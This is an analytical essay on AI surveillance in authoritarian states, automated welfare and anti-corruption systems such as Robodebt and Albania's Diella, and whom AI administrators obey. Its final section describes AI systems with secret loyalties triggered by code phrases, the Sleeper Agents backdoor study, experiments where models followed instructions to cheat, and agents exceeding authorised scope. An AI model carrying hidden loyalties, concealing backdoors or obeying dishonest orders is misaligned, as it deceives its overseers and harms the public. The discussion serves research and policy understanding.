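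A government that uses AI for surveillance can monitor a whole population without a staff like the Stasi's, but it can act against only as many people as its officers can handle. The main benefit to the government is that it can choose those people from the entire country, not just from those its informants happened to hear about. It could first do without the staff who listen to calls and read letters, including the occasional one who leaks information.

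## Whether AI surveillance has strengthened the regimes that use it

China's police have used digital surveillance for more than twenty years, long enough for researchers to ask whether it has made the government more secure. Surveillance could reduce protest, help the regime last longer, or put power in fewer hands within it. One of these can happen without the others. A ruler might suppress protest but still lose office to his own generals, or a party might rule for decades while its leaders share power.

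The most careful studies examine protest and repression in China. Their data end between 2007 and 2020, before police could use today's language models to read messages, so the studies cover older databases, cameras and facial recognition.

### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats of unrest from 2014 to 2020. In 28,023 of the contracts, public security agencies bought from companies that make facial recognition software. When a prefecture (an area usually centred on a city) had one standard deviation more unrest in one quarter, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next.

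This makes the effect on later protest hard to measure. If police buy facial recognition where they expect unrest, a simple comparison might make the software look like the cause. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. They predicted how much unrest each prefecture would have from 18 weather measurements and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They checked whether weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where police already owned more facial recognition.

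AI surveillance has strengthened the regimes that use it by reducing unrest. Where there was an average amount of facial recognition, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest led to about 17 more events per quarter. Where there was one standard deviation more facial recognition, the same change in weather led to about 13 more. Cameras alone made no difference, but cameras and facial recognition together cut the effect of the weather by more than half. Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect, which suggests that the reduction came from police systems rather than from a local government's general enthusiasm for technology.

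These figures describe surges of unrest. In average weather, the same extra facial recognition was associated with only about 0.15 fewer events a quarter, though this may understate the effect because police bought more where they expected trouble. The main result narrowly misses the 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance in the simplest analysis but meets it when the researchers control for population. A few very restless prefectures probably have a large influence on the results, since the average prefecture had only 2.4 events a quarter. On this evidence, facial recognition probably helped police contain some unrest, but Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

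### Arrests instead of welfare

A ruler who fears an uprising can arrest the people likely to lead it or spend money to keep everyone else content. Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt* (2020) that the choice depends on how much the ruler knows about his opponents. Services such as hospitals win over moderate opponents without anyone identifying them. Arrests work better against radicals, but only if the police can tell who they are.

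Better surveillance can make repression cheaper than welfare by helping police identify likely protest organisers. Suppose a town has 100,000 residents, of whom 100 might organise a protest. Spending 100 yuan on services for each resident costs 10 million yuan, while arresting just the 100 potential organisers, at 20,000 yuan each, costs 2 million. But if only one arrest in ten catches an organiser, the police need 1,000 arrests, which cost 20 million yuan and anger 900 innocent people.

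Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a national police system. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafes and stations. About 40 prefectures had finished that phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared the two groups before and after 2005. Counties in the early prefectures then spent about 4 to 12 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical method. This spending excludes the cost of the Golden Shield itself.

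The second phase added street cameras, which 660 counties piloted between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners using a US congressional commission's database, which had 4,531 usable records of detentions from 2006 to 2017. On average, each pilot county detained about 0.1 more people a year than it would have without the cameras. The average county detained 0.13 people a year, so this nearly doubled political arrests. Across all the pilot counties, though, it adds up to only about 60 extra prisoners a year. The effect remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

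Welfare spending grew more slowly after 2005 in the counties with early surveillance. These counties spent about 31 million yuan a year less on welfare than they otherwise would have, and about 29 million more on security. Education spending showed no clear change. In the later camera pilots, counties had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than expected, but about as many school pupils and welfare centres as expected.

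The increases in security spending and arrests are fairly convincing evidence because the two groups of counties had followed similar trends before the surveillance began. The smaller harvests in the pilot counties are weaker evidence. Xu treats them as a sign of less government support for farming, but towns expanding over farmland could also have caused them.

By 2017 the pilot counties were no longer arresting more people than other counties. The police may have caught most of the organisers by then, or the organisers may have learned to hide, but Xu cannot tell which from his data. He also did not measure whether protest fell. His study is therefore stronger evidence that surveillance made life worse for citizens than that it made their rulers safer.

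### The dictator's information problem

A feared ruler has trouble finding out what people think. Citizens praise him in public whatever their real opinion, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Officials hide bad news because they may be blamed for it. The ruler therefore misjudges how serious his problems are, and political scientists call this the dictator's information problem.

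Suppose 30 per cent of the public oppose a ruler, but only one opponent in ten admits it, so he sees 3 per cent opposition. After he orders a crackdown, real opposition rises to 40 per cent, but only one opponent in twenty now dares to admit it. He sees opposition fall to 2 per cent and concludes that the crackdown worked.

Officials also introduce errors. *Juking the Stats*, a study of China, explains that superiors judge local officials by economic statistics because proper audits are expensive, which gives the officials a reason to falsify the statistics. In the model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, the problem is self-reinforcing. Repression protects a ruler for now but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he comes to prefer loyal advisers to competent ones and makes worse decisions.

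AI might help by bypassing the officials. If software takes messages and location records directly from phone companies, district officers can't leave out the bad news. The messages would also include things that people tell their friends but would never tell a pollster.

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace expect AI to make dictators' decisions worse, because it can reflect a regime's ideology back at it and leave leaders more confident in their mistakes. They offer little direct evidence. In a 2023 Crooked Timber post, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, one of them calls the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and recommends research by the political scientist Eddie Yang that tests a similar idea.

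Yang ran an experiment with AI and data on Chinese censorship. According to his abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes* (2023), AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. A model learns to recognise dissent from examples, and a frightened public provides few. Accuracy fell further in crises, when people suddenly said what they really thought. Adding more data did not easily solve the problem, presumably because much of it would come from the same frightened people.

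Yang also found that autocracies can get around the problem by using data from free countries. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts describe a two-way exchange in which autocracies can use data from democracies to improve repressive AI, while AI in democracies absorbs data that censorship has distorted. Language models probably make it easier for autocracies to use foreign data, because the models learn from text written all over the world. A model trained on Taiwanese newspapers may well correctly interpret a joke that censors removed from the Chinese internet years ago.

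Better training does not help if people stop writing down what they think. A model that understands jokes about the president may still find none if people know that it reads their messages. AI seems likely to help a ruler most with facts that are hard to hide, such as where people went and whom they called. It will probably help less with estimating how many people would join an uprising.

Surveillance can even help officials deceive their superiors. Chinese petitioners travel to provincial capitals or Beijing to complain, often about local officials. Xu describes how the Golden Shield alerted local police when a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket, so they could send officers to stop the journey. The local police learned more about the petitioner, but the government in Beijing may never have heard the complaint.

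*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) adds that officials can also manipulate the software's output. They may suppress alerts when the central government wants stability and inflate them when it wants vigilance. Companies that sell the software also have reasons to overstate its accuracy. A risk score can therefore contain the same lies as a district officer's report while looking more objective.

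### Punishing the innocent or missing opponents

Even when the software's estimates are undistorted, someone must decide how likely a person has to be an opponent before the police act. The software may estimate a 5 per cent chance for one woman and a 60 per cent chance for another. With a low cutoff, the police miss fewer opponents but punish many innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

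A little algebra shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the chance that a person is an opponent, *M* the cost to the ruler of missing an opponent, and *F* the cost to him of punishing an innocent person. He gains by acting when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If missing an opponent is nine times as bad for a ruler as punishing an innocent person, he should act against anyone whose chance of being an opponent is above 10 per cent. If wrongful punishments then cause so much anger that the two mistakes become equally bad for him, the cutoff rises to 50 per cent.

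Anastasopoulos and Lian think that rulers swing between strictness and leniency for this reason, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's response to COVID-19. For nearly three years, the government enforced strict lockdowns, partly through the health codes that officials in Zhengzhou misused against bank customers. Protests spread across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December the government lifted many restrictions, although police detained some protesters.

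The example fits only partly, because the codes enforced health rules rather than acting on predictions about loyalty, and the government had other reasons to change course, including economic strain and a variant that officials described as weaker. It does show that a government with very extensive surveillance can still fail to prevent protests that spread from city to city. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words for a filter to detect.

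Better AI could make the dilemma much smaller, although Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that it cannot remove it. If the software could place nearly everyone close to 0 or 100 per cent, moving the cutoff from 10 to 50 per cent would affect few people. Anastasopoulos and Lian's best replies are that real opponents are rare, which leads to many false alarms, as in any search for strike organisers, and that people adapt by inventing new slang or leaving their phones at home, so software trained on last year's protests may miss this year's.

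A ruler can also escape the dilemma by not caring whom he punishes. Police in Xinjiang, in western China, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to watch the Uyghur minority. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites investigations which found that simple rules, rather than machine learning, determined whom the police detained. Officials could report things like donations to a mosque. In terms of the formula, the government treated *F* as almost zero for Uyghurs, so even very crude software was enough for mass detention.

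The belief that software is watching can deter people even when it isn't. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking. The bluff weakens when people see the software fail. In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong uses a mathematical model and finds that surveillance can discourage dissent or encourage it. People may keep quiet because they expect a well-informed government to repress more, but where they have access to public information, surveillance can also help them coordinate and give them more reason to act.

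Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI helps rulers identify known people, filter predictable content and sort leads for human officers. This is consistent with the two Chinese studies. It is much easier for police to recognise someone at a second protest than to predict who will attend the first.

### Whether regimes last longer

Fewer protests should help a regime survive, but most dictatorships survive most protests, so the benefit could be small. Cross-country studies have found that dictatorships that rely more on digital repression tend to last longer. These studies cannot show that the technology is the reason, because a regime that was already secure has more time and money to build such systems. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a review of research on digital dictatorship, calls for more comparative studies.

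Better studies may not settle the question soon, because regimes rarely fall. Suppose a typical dictatorship has a 3 per cent chance of falling each year and AI surveillance halves that to 1.5 per cent. Over ten years, about eight of 30 dictatorships without it would fall, compared with about four of 30 with it. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size, even though halving the risk would greatly benefit the rulers.

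In Iran, AI surveillance did not prevent the largest protests since 1979. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory dress code. Women kept breaking it, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests across all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

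Surveillance might also help a regime by helping the economy grow. Beraja and colleagues found that when a facial recognition company won its first police contract after local unrest, it produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 per cent. Some were for ordinary commercial customers, and the company became about three times as likely to start exporting. These contracts may therefore support economic growth as well as political control, but the study counted products rather than profits, and facial recognition is a small part of China's economy.

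### Who gains power within the regime

If software replaces informants and soldiers, the ruler should depend on fewer people. Xu suggests, as a subject for future research, that digital surveillance lowers the risk of a military takeover, because a ruler who can arrest organisers early relies less on troops to put down a revolt.

The closest thing to evidence comes from Beraja and colleagues, who found that a year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. That fits the many-hands argument, since an officer at a desk is less likely to face a crowd and refuse an order. But the police still needed officers, and hiring fewer does not show that anyone at the top gained power.

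The gains may even go to lower-level officials. Local governments made the purchases that Beraja and colleagues studied, and local police stopped petitioners. The central government has tried to keep control of some of the technology. Since March 2022, China's internet regulator has required large platforms to register details of any recommendation algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This gives Beijing more power over the companies, although officials may not understand the algorithms that companies register.

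Xi Jinping's career shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of surveillance. China abolished its presidential term limits in 2018, at a time when police forces across the country were buying facial recognition. But Xi had gained his dominance largely through party appointments and an anti-corruption campaign, which both relied on people. No study described here tests whether surveillance made it easier for him to gain power.

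### Similar systems in democracies

In a democracy, surveillance could strengthen whoever holds office against voters, courts and minorities. Sania and colleagues compared six systems from countries with very different governments, using public records, audits and journalists' investigations. They followed each system through ten stages, from original idea to current use, and looked for features that enable authoritarian practices such as unaccountable force or arrests before a protest.

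| System | Place and purpose | What Sania and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Flock | United States, licence-plate readers | Private customers face weaker oversight than the police |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, finding suspects | Operators have wide discretion and follow inconsistent procedures |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, detecting welfare fraud | In tests it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and the city scrapped it after audits |
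| Lavender | Gaza, choosing Israeli military targets | Investigations describe a 10 per cent error rate and 20-second checks, while the army says analysts verify targets |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, policing | It combines medical, location and other records to monitor Uyghurs |
| Sfera | Moscow, face payments on the metro | Police had used it to detain 141 people over protests by 2022 |

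Similar features appeared under every kind of government. Officials merged databases that other departments had built for other purposes, and the required human checks often did not happen. Sania and colleagues conclude that regime type does not determine whether a system enables authoritarian practices, and that even a system with limited capabilities can enable them.

The method Sania and colleagues used cannot show that the effects were equally bad everywhere. They chose systems with enough public documentation to study, and left the features that might limit harm for later research. Those features seem to have mattered in Amsterdam, where auditors could publish what they found and the city could act on it. SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six systems that officials are known to have formally dismantled. The researchers also did not measure whether any government became harder to remove.

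Studies of dictatorships can miss the danger of surveillance networks that no central authority controls. Central authorities control the Moscow and Xinjiang systems, whereas Flock's customers, who include police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations, own the data that their local cameras collect. This scattered control makes the network harder to dismantle, because no single public authority decides for all its users, though it might seem safer because no single ruler commands the network. Informal sharing with local police already gives federal agencies a way round state limits on the data. A future government could gain access to much of a national surveillance system without building one or asking a legislature to approve it.

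## Whether automated administration has reduced corruption

Governments have automated the payment of benefits and, less often, the policing of their own officials. These programmes allow a fairly direct test of an idea behind both AI-run surveillance and AI rule, which is that officials abuse their discretion and a government can end the abuse by taking that discretion away.

The economist Robert Klitgaard summed up the usual theory in *Controlling Corruption* (1988) with a formula: corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. A clerk can demand a bribe for a permit if nobody else issues it, he may refuse it, and nobody checks his reasons. The formula is a memory aid, not a measured relationship, but it shows that discretion is only part of the problem. Software that replaces the clerk leaves the monopoly in place, and it may reduce accountability if applicants can't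 find out who wrote its rules.

### Payment cards in Andhra Pradesh

The best evidence in favour of automation comes from *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016), which tested biometric payment cards in two welfare programmes in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. One guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. The other pays small pensions, mostly to old people, widows and disabled people.

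Before the cards, a village official called a field assistant recorded who had worked, and the state released wages according to his records. Many workers, especially those who couldn't read, gave him their passbooks, so he collected their money as well. If a worker had earned 100 rupees, the assistant could report 150, hand over 90 and keep 60.

The new card stored the worker's fingerprints. At each payment a machine selected a finger at random, checked it against the card and printed a receipt. The state also moved payments from post offices to banks, whose contractors hired local women to hand out the cash in each village.

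A lottery determined which subdistricts got the cards first. Without it, the best-run subdistricts might have adopted the cards first, making the cards look more effective than they were. The researchers compared 112 subdistricts that got the cards early with 45 that waited more than two years, in districts with about 19 million people. They surveyed about 8,100 households in 2012.

Leakage is money the government pays out that never reaches the intended recipients. In the work programme, it was 30.7 per cent in subdistricts without cards and 18 per cent in those with them. The government spent about the same in both, but households in the card areas earned 24 per cent more from the programme. Pension leakage was much lower to begin with, and it fell by nearly half. The researchers estimate that the cards cut leakage in the work programme by $38.5 million a year, more than nine times the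 cost of running them there.

The two leakage percentages are uncertain. Households held 1.9 job cards on average, so comparing a household's earnings with the official payments for one card made leakage seem negative. The researchers corrected for this by scaling up the official payments, which made the estimate less precise. If the smartcards had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap between the two percentages at least this large about one time in nine. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the simpler comparison, in rupees per week, and stronger still for the rise in earnings.

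Field assistants could still invent work, but it became harder for them to collect the wages for it. They seem to have responded by providing more real work, since the share of households that worked in the programme rose by 7 percentage points. Leakage fell only among people who had received cards, which suggests that the fingerprints reduced theft. Payments also arrived sooner, but for everyone in the villages that had switched to the banks, with or without a card, so better organisation was probably the cause.

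The cards took one kind of discretion away from village officials, who tried to regain it. Some tried to influence the choice of the women who paid out the cash, and others tried to delay the cards by citing problems they were causing. Senior officials backed the project and mostly overcame this resistance. They also decided not to ban payments without a fingerprint, so fictitious names stayed on the lists. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* cautions that other states may struggle to copy the project, because Andhra Pradesh had more administrative capacity than many Indian states and put a lot of political effort into the cards.

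### Stricter checks in Jharkhand

The same three economists found a much worse trade-off in Jharkhand, a poorer state that sells subsidised grain through private dealers. The state began requiring customers to confirm their identity with a fingerprint, using Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system. In an experiment covering about 15 million people, this requirement did not reduce leakage by itself, because a fingerprint shows who came to the shop but not how much grain the dealer handed over. People who had not already registered an Aadhaar number received about 10 per cent less.

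In 2017 the state began using the machines' records to calculate how much grain each dealer should have left, and cut the dealer's next delivery by that amount. Many dealers no longer had the grain, presumably because they had sold it, and they passed part of the cut on to their customers. Leakage fell a good deal, but households also received less grain, and the state gave up the policy within months.

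*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports that corruption fell over the whole period, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point. The state was also cancelling ration cards that it thought belonged to people who did not exist. The researchers found that close to 88 per cent of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households, according to The Wire.

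In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze and his co-authors call even the mixed verdict misleading. They think the brief episode of smaller deliveries doesn't change their diagnosis of "pain without gain". The experiment seems to support them on the fingerprint requirement considered by itself. The remaining dispute is largely about how much credit a policy deserves for a fall in leakage that came with a cut in rations.

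A ration dealer who knows his customers can serve a woman whose fingerprints have worn away after decades of manual work, but he can also cheat her. If a machine requires a fingerprint match, he can't serve her, though he may still be able to cheat her. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar now recommend that such systems include an offline fallback for people whom the machine rejects. That seems right, but a fallback returns some discretion to the dealer, so a state that wants to feed everyone has to accept a little more theft.

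### Zero Trust

The Indian systems monitored clerks and shopkeepers for a state government that wanted this oversight, whereas China tried software that monitored the officials themselves. Chen described it in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, a 2019 South China Morning Post article. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's discipline bodies had built a system, nicknamed Zero Trust, that could search more than 150 government databases. It looked for signs such as a jump in an official's savings or a relative bidding for a government contract. It then estimated the chance of corruption and alerted the authorities if it passed a set level. It could also check satellite images to see whether a village had got the road the government had paid for.

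Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials since 2012 in a trial limited to 30 counties and cities. Most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. The people running the trial chose mainly poor, remote counties to avoid large-scale resistance from powerful bureaucrats. Even so, at least three local governments in Hunan province had switched the system off, and the researchers saw little hope of expanding it nationwide.

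The count of 8,721 officials doesn't show that the software reduced corruption. The Party disciplined more than 1.4 million people across China in roughly the same years. The system caught about 0.6 per cent of that total, in places that made up 1 per cent of the country's administrative area. Human inspectors might have caught many of the same officials. Nobody appears to have compared corruption in these counties with that in similar counties without the software.

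The headline suggests that officials turned Zero Trust off because it worked too well. Chen's sources for this were mainly unnamed people who had helped build it, and the local authorities did not reply to him. Officials also had reasonable objections. No law authorised a computer to search the databases, and the system explained poorly why it had flagged someone. But officials with something to hide plausibly disliked it too, and they would not have needed to defeat the software if they could stop using it.

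Zero Trust also left inspectors plenty of discretion. An official in one of the places still using it said that humans always made the final decision. A superior could quietly warn a suspect before he got into deeper trouble, and could presumably choose whom to warn.

China is still trying to use AI against corruption. Reuters' *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that in early 2026 the central government published guidelines for using AI to flag signs of bid-rigging and supervise the committees that judge bids. State television had described a case in Zhejiang province in which AI flagged several tenders. Investigators then found that an administrator had taken bribes to pay off committee members, and a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. RSIS's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* mentions a March 2025 case in which inspectors using the language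 model DeepSeek found that three dead people were still receiving old-age subsidies.

The authorities chose to publicise these cases, but they suggest that AI can produce useful leads. RSIS also warns that such tools could centralise power. Party inspectors can't follow up thousands of leads, so even accurate software would still allow selective enforcement against a leader's rivals.

### An AI minister in Albania

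In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to an AI avatar called Diella. It had started that January as a chatbot that helped people use online government services. Its new task was public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, which has long been one of the most corrupt parts of Albanian government. According to DW, Rama promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

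Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* quotes him calling Albania "a nation of cousins", where fair decisions are difficult because everybody knows somebody. That is a reasonable argument for using software, which has no family or friends to favour. But he also said that the government was giving Diella only the job of processing data quickly, not the power to govern or make final decisions.

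Diella has even less power in practice. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that after a year Diella had no staff, budget or ministry of its own. The head of the public procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. A digital expert in Tirana described it as an ordinary online service with a human face and a name. Albania's experience therefore doesn't yet show whether an AI system makes procurement less corrupt.

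Diella's chain of command leads to the prime minister. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed and runs Diella, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and Anliker notes that the agency reports directly to him. Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports Rama's half-joking remark that Diella is his daughter and "very loyal to her father". A decree cited by Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, makes Rama responsible for setting the system up and for how it functions, but the government has not said who would be legally responsible for a particular decision. The opposition asked whom the police should arrest if Diella enabled a fraud.

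In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors had AKSHI's director and her deputy placed under house arrest. According to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, prosecutors allege that senior AKSHI officials rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Digi24 reports that the charges in the case include the kidnapping of a technology entrepreneur to make him withdraw from a tender. The authorities have frozen more than €40 million in assets. According to Politiko, critics had complained for years about AKSHI's secret tenders, which the agency justified on national security grounds.

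Nobody had been convicted by early September 2026, and the contracts for Diella were not among the suspect tenders, according to 24 Ore's *OCCRP*, an Albanian account of an investigation by a network of reporters. ABC Color also found no sign that anyone had used the Diella platform for wrongdoing. But if the allegations are true, the people building Diella, a minister with no friends or relatives to favour, were fixing contracts for their own associates. The software could not have prevented this, because AKSHI did its own buying outside it.

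Diella's future depends partly on the courts. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who bears responsibility for its decisions. The actor whose face and voice it uses is suing to suspend it, because she says she agreed only to the original chatbot. Rama has meanwhile announced a second system, Gjoni, for particular kinds of procurement. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, contrary to the original idea, losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. This change is sensible and perhaps the most promising part of the plan, since it adds accountability even if the software is poor. However, Rama announced Gjoni while presenting a new model of centralised procurement, which is easier to inspect than buying by dozens of separate offices but gives whoever controls it many more contracts to trade for bribes.

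### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, caused harm through software that applied a rule exactly as senior officials intended, not through bribery.

From 2016 the scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income while she received benefits from January to June. The software would calculate her income as A$1,000 in each of those fortnights, and the government would demand money back. She would then have to find old payslips to prove the calculation wrong.

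Australian law based benefits on what people earned each fortnight, so an average could not prove a debt. Government lawyers had pointed this out in 2014. The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that the proposal put to cabinet had not disclosed the problem.

Staff had previously treated mismatches in tax data mainly as a reason to investigate, and often asked employers for records. They handled about 20,000 cases a year, while the automated scheme sent up to 20,000 letters a week. Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. At the old rate, staff would have needed more than twenty years to accuse that many people, even if they had made the same mistake in every case.

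Some people inside the system objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors in 2017 that the scheme was charging people money they did not owe. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The department neither appealed his rulings nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other people with the same sort of debt had no way to learn of them.

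The scheme was stopped by a lawsuit that Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought on behalf of Deanna Amato. The government had taken her tax refund to pay a supposed debt of about A$2,750. When officials checked her real earnings, they found she owed A$1.48. In November 2019, with her case close to judgment, the government stopped relying on averages alone and then conceded that her debt was unlawful. The next year, after a class action had begun, it agreed to refund hundreds of thousands of people.

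Automation did not create the unlawful rule, and ministers could have ordered staff to apply it by hand. But thousands of people would then have had to send out demands that many of them could see were wrong. Taylor had noticed the mistake because she knew how to do the calculation properly. With the software in place, people like her no longer saw most of the cases.

### From clerks to designers

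In all five cases, more senior people made the larger decisions, and the power to stop the system was sometimes given to an awkward choice of person or body.

| Case | Discretion that the software reduced | Who made the larger choices | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh | Village officials' chance to collect other people's wages | Senior state officials and the banks they hired | The state government |
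| Jharkhand | Dealers' freedom to serve people without identification | State officials who set the checks and cancelled cards | The state government |
| Zero Trust | Officials' ability to hide unusual wealth | Party inspectors and the system's builders | The local governments it watched |
| Diella | None so far, on the public evidence | The prime minister and AKSHI | The prime minister, and perhaps the courts |
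| Robodebt | Benefit staff's checks on individual debts | Ministers and senior officials | The government, which did so only when it faced a court |

Moving discretion upwards can still reduce corruption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state pays benefits through 1,000 clerks, and that one in ten is corrupt and steals a third of the money he handles. The state loses about 3.3 per cent of its benefits budget every year. If one contractor's software made all the payments instead, and the contractor had the same one in ten chance of being corrupt and stealing a third, the average loss would be the same. But the state would most likely lose nothing, with a one in ten chance of losing a third of the whole budget.

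Automation lowers the average loss to corruption only if the people who run the software are more honest than the clerks or easier to watch. They may well be easier to watch, since inspecting one contractor costs far less than inspecting 1,000 clerks. But the head of a digital agency can sometimes choose his own inspector or call his accounts a matter of national security, which a village clerk usually can't do.

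Human officials kept final authority in all these cases and could change or abandon every system, so none is an example of AI rule. Most of the software was also far simpler than current AI. The cards matched fingerprints, and Robodebt's main calculation was division. The cases therefore provide almost no evidence about how a capable AI system with final authority would behave. They provide better evidence about how governments would choose, buy and install one, because an AI ruler would also get its first aims from people with interests of their own.

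These cases are more relevant to AI that works under human rules, where the results are encouraging for narrow tasks that outsiders can check. A worker in Andhra Pradesh could count her cash and compare it with the receipt, but an Australian who received a Robodebt letter often had to reconstruct years of payslips to tell that the government was wrong.

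## Whom AI administrators would obey

Robodebt's software could only apply the unlawful rule it was programmed with. A more capable AI system could read the benefits law, compare it with its instructions and notice the conflict, as Colleen Taylor did. Whether it then refused to apply the rule would depend on how its developer had trained it, and anyone able to retrain it could later stop it from refusing.

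### One master, open or hidden

If a president has every military drone take commands only from his office, the drones have a singular loyalty. The arrangement is visible, so a legislature could forbid it in advance. But legislators may see nothing unusual in it, because armies already obey a commander-in-chief. The difference between these drones and human soldiers, who can refuse orders, would matter only once he gave an unlawful one.

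A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group. The system may behave normally until it meets a trigger, such as a code phrase, or it may quietly slant its advice all the time. A developer's chief executive could order such a loyalty, or a foreign spy with access to the training could insert it. The coup report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar adds that an AI system that helps to build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them. Several ministries might then buy different models that all served the same person.

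In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, built something similar on a small scale. They trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. When they searched for bad behaviour and penalised it, the models mostly got better at hiding it. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how easily one employee could do the same without colleagues noticing.

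### Who cheats when told to

The many-hands argument assumes that AI systems would carry out orders that many people would refuse. Köbis and colleagues tested a mild version of this in experiments published in *Nature* in 2025. Participants earned more by reporting higher die rolls in one task and by under-reporting income for tax in another. Some participants wrote instructions, and either another person or a language model then made the reports.

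When the instructions were to cheat as much as possible, about 25 to 40 per cent of the human agents complied, compared with roughly 60 to 95 per cent of the models' responses, depending on the task and model. Explicitly forbidding the models to misreport in that task reduced their cheating but usually didn't end it, and general reminders to behave ethically had less effect.

People also cheated more when they didn't have to say explicitly that they wanted to cheat. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they could set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Similarly, an official who would never ask a clerk to invent a debt might be comfortable telling software to maximise debt recoveries.

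These were small frauds for small sums, and the models dated from 2024 or earlier. A model that misreports a die roll might still refuse to help with a coup, and developers can train models to refuse. The human agents also refused far more often than the 1 per cent used in the earlier calculation about 500 officials, but nobody was threatening them with prison for refusing. The results support the assumption that models are more obedient than people by default, at least for minor dishonesty.

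Obedience to bad instructions doesn't make a system reliable, and in 2026 AI agents repeatedly went beyond the scope their developers had authorised.

### Does a dictator need sincere machines?

*Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that such unpredictability will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they can't frighten AI agents or count on them for more than simulated loyalty. An agent can also copy itself or move across borders. On this view, AI also puts people out of work, so the regime faces more discontented citizens while depending on agents it can't control.

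The point about sincerity seems weak. Guards' feelings matter to a ruler only because they affect how the guards behave. Yoon's bodyguards blocked investigators in early January 2025 and mostly stood aside less than two weeks later. A machine that simulated loyalty perfectly, even when the ruler was losing, would serve him better than those guards served Yoon. Instead of punishing a disobedient system, he can delete or retrain it.

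The argument is stronger if the simulation is imperfect. A regime may test its AI police in thousands of ordinary situations and still not know what they will do in a revolution. If every officer is a copy of the same model, one flaw could affect the whole force. A dictator who understood this might keep some human guards, but a careless one and the people living under him might discover the flaw too late.

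### AI that refuses unlawful orders

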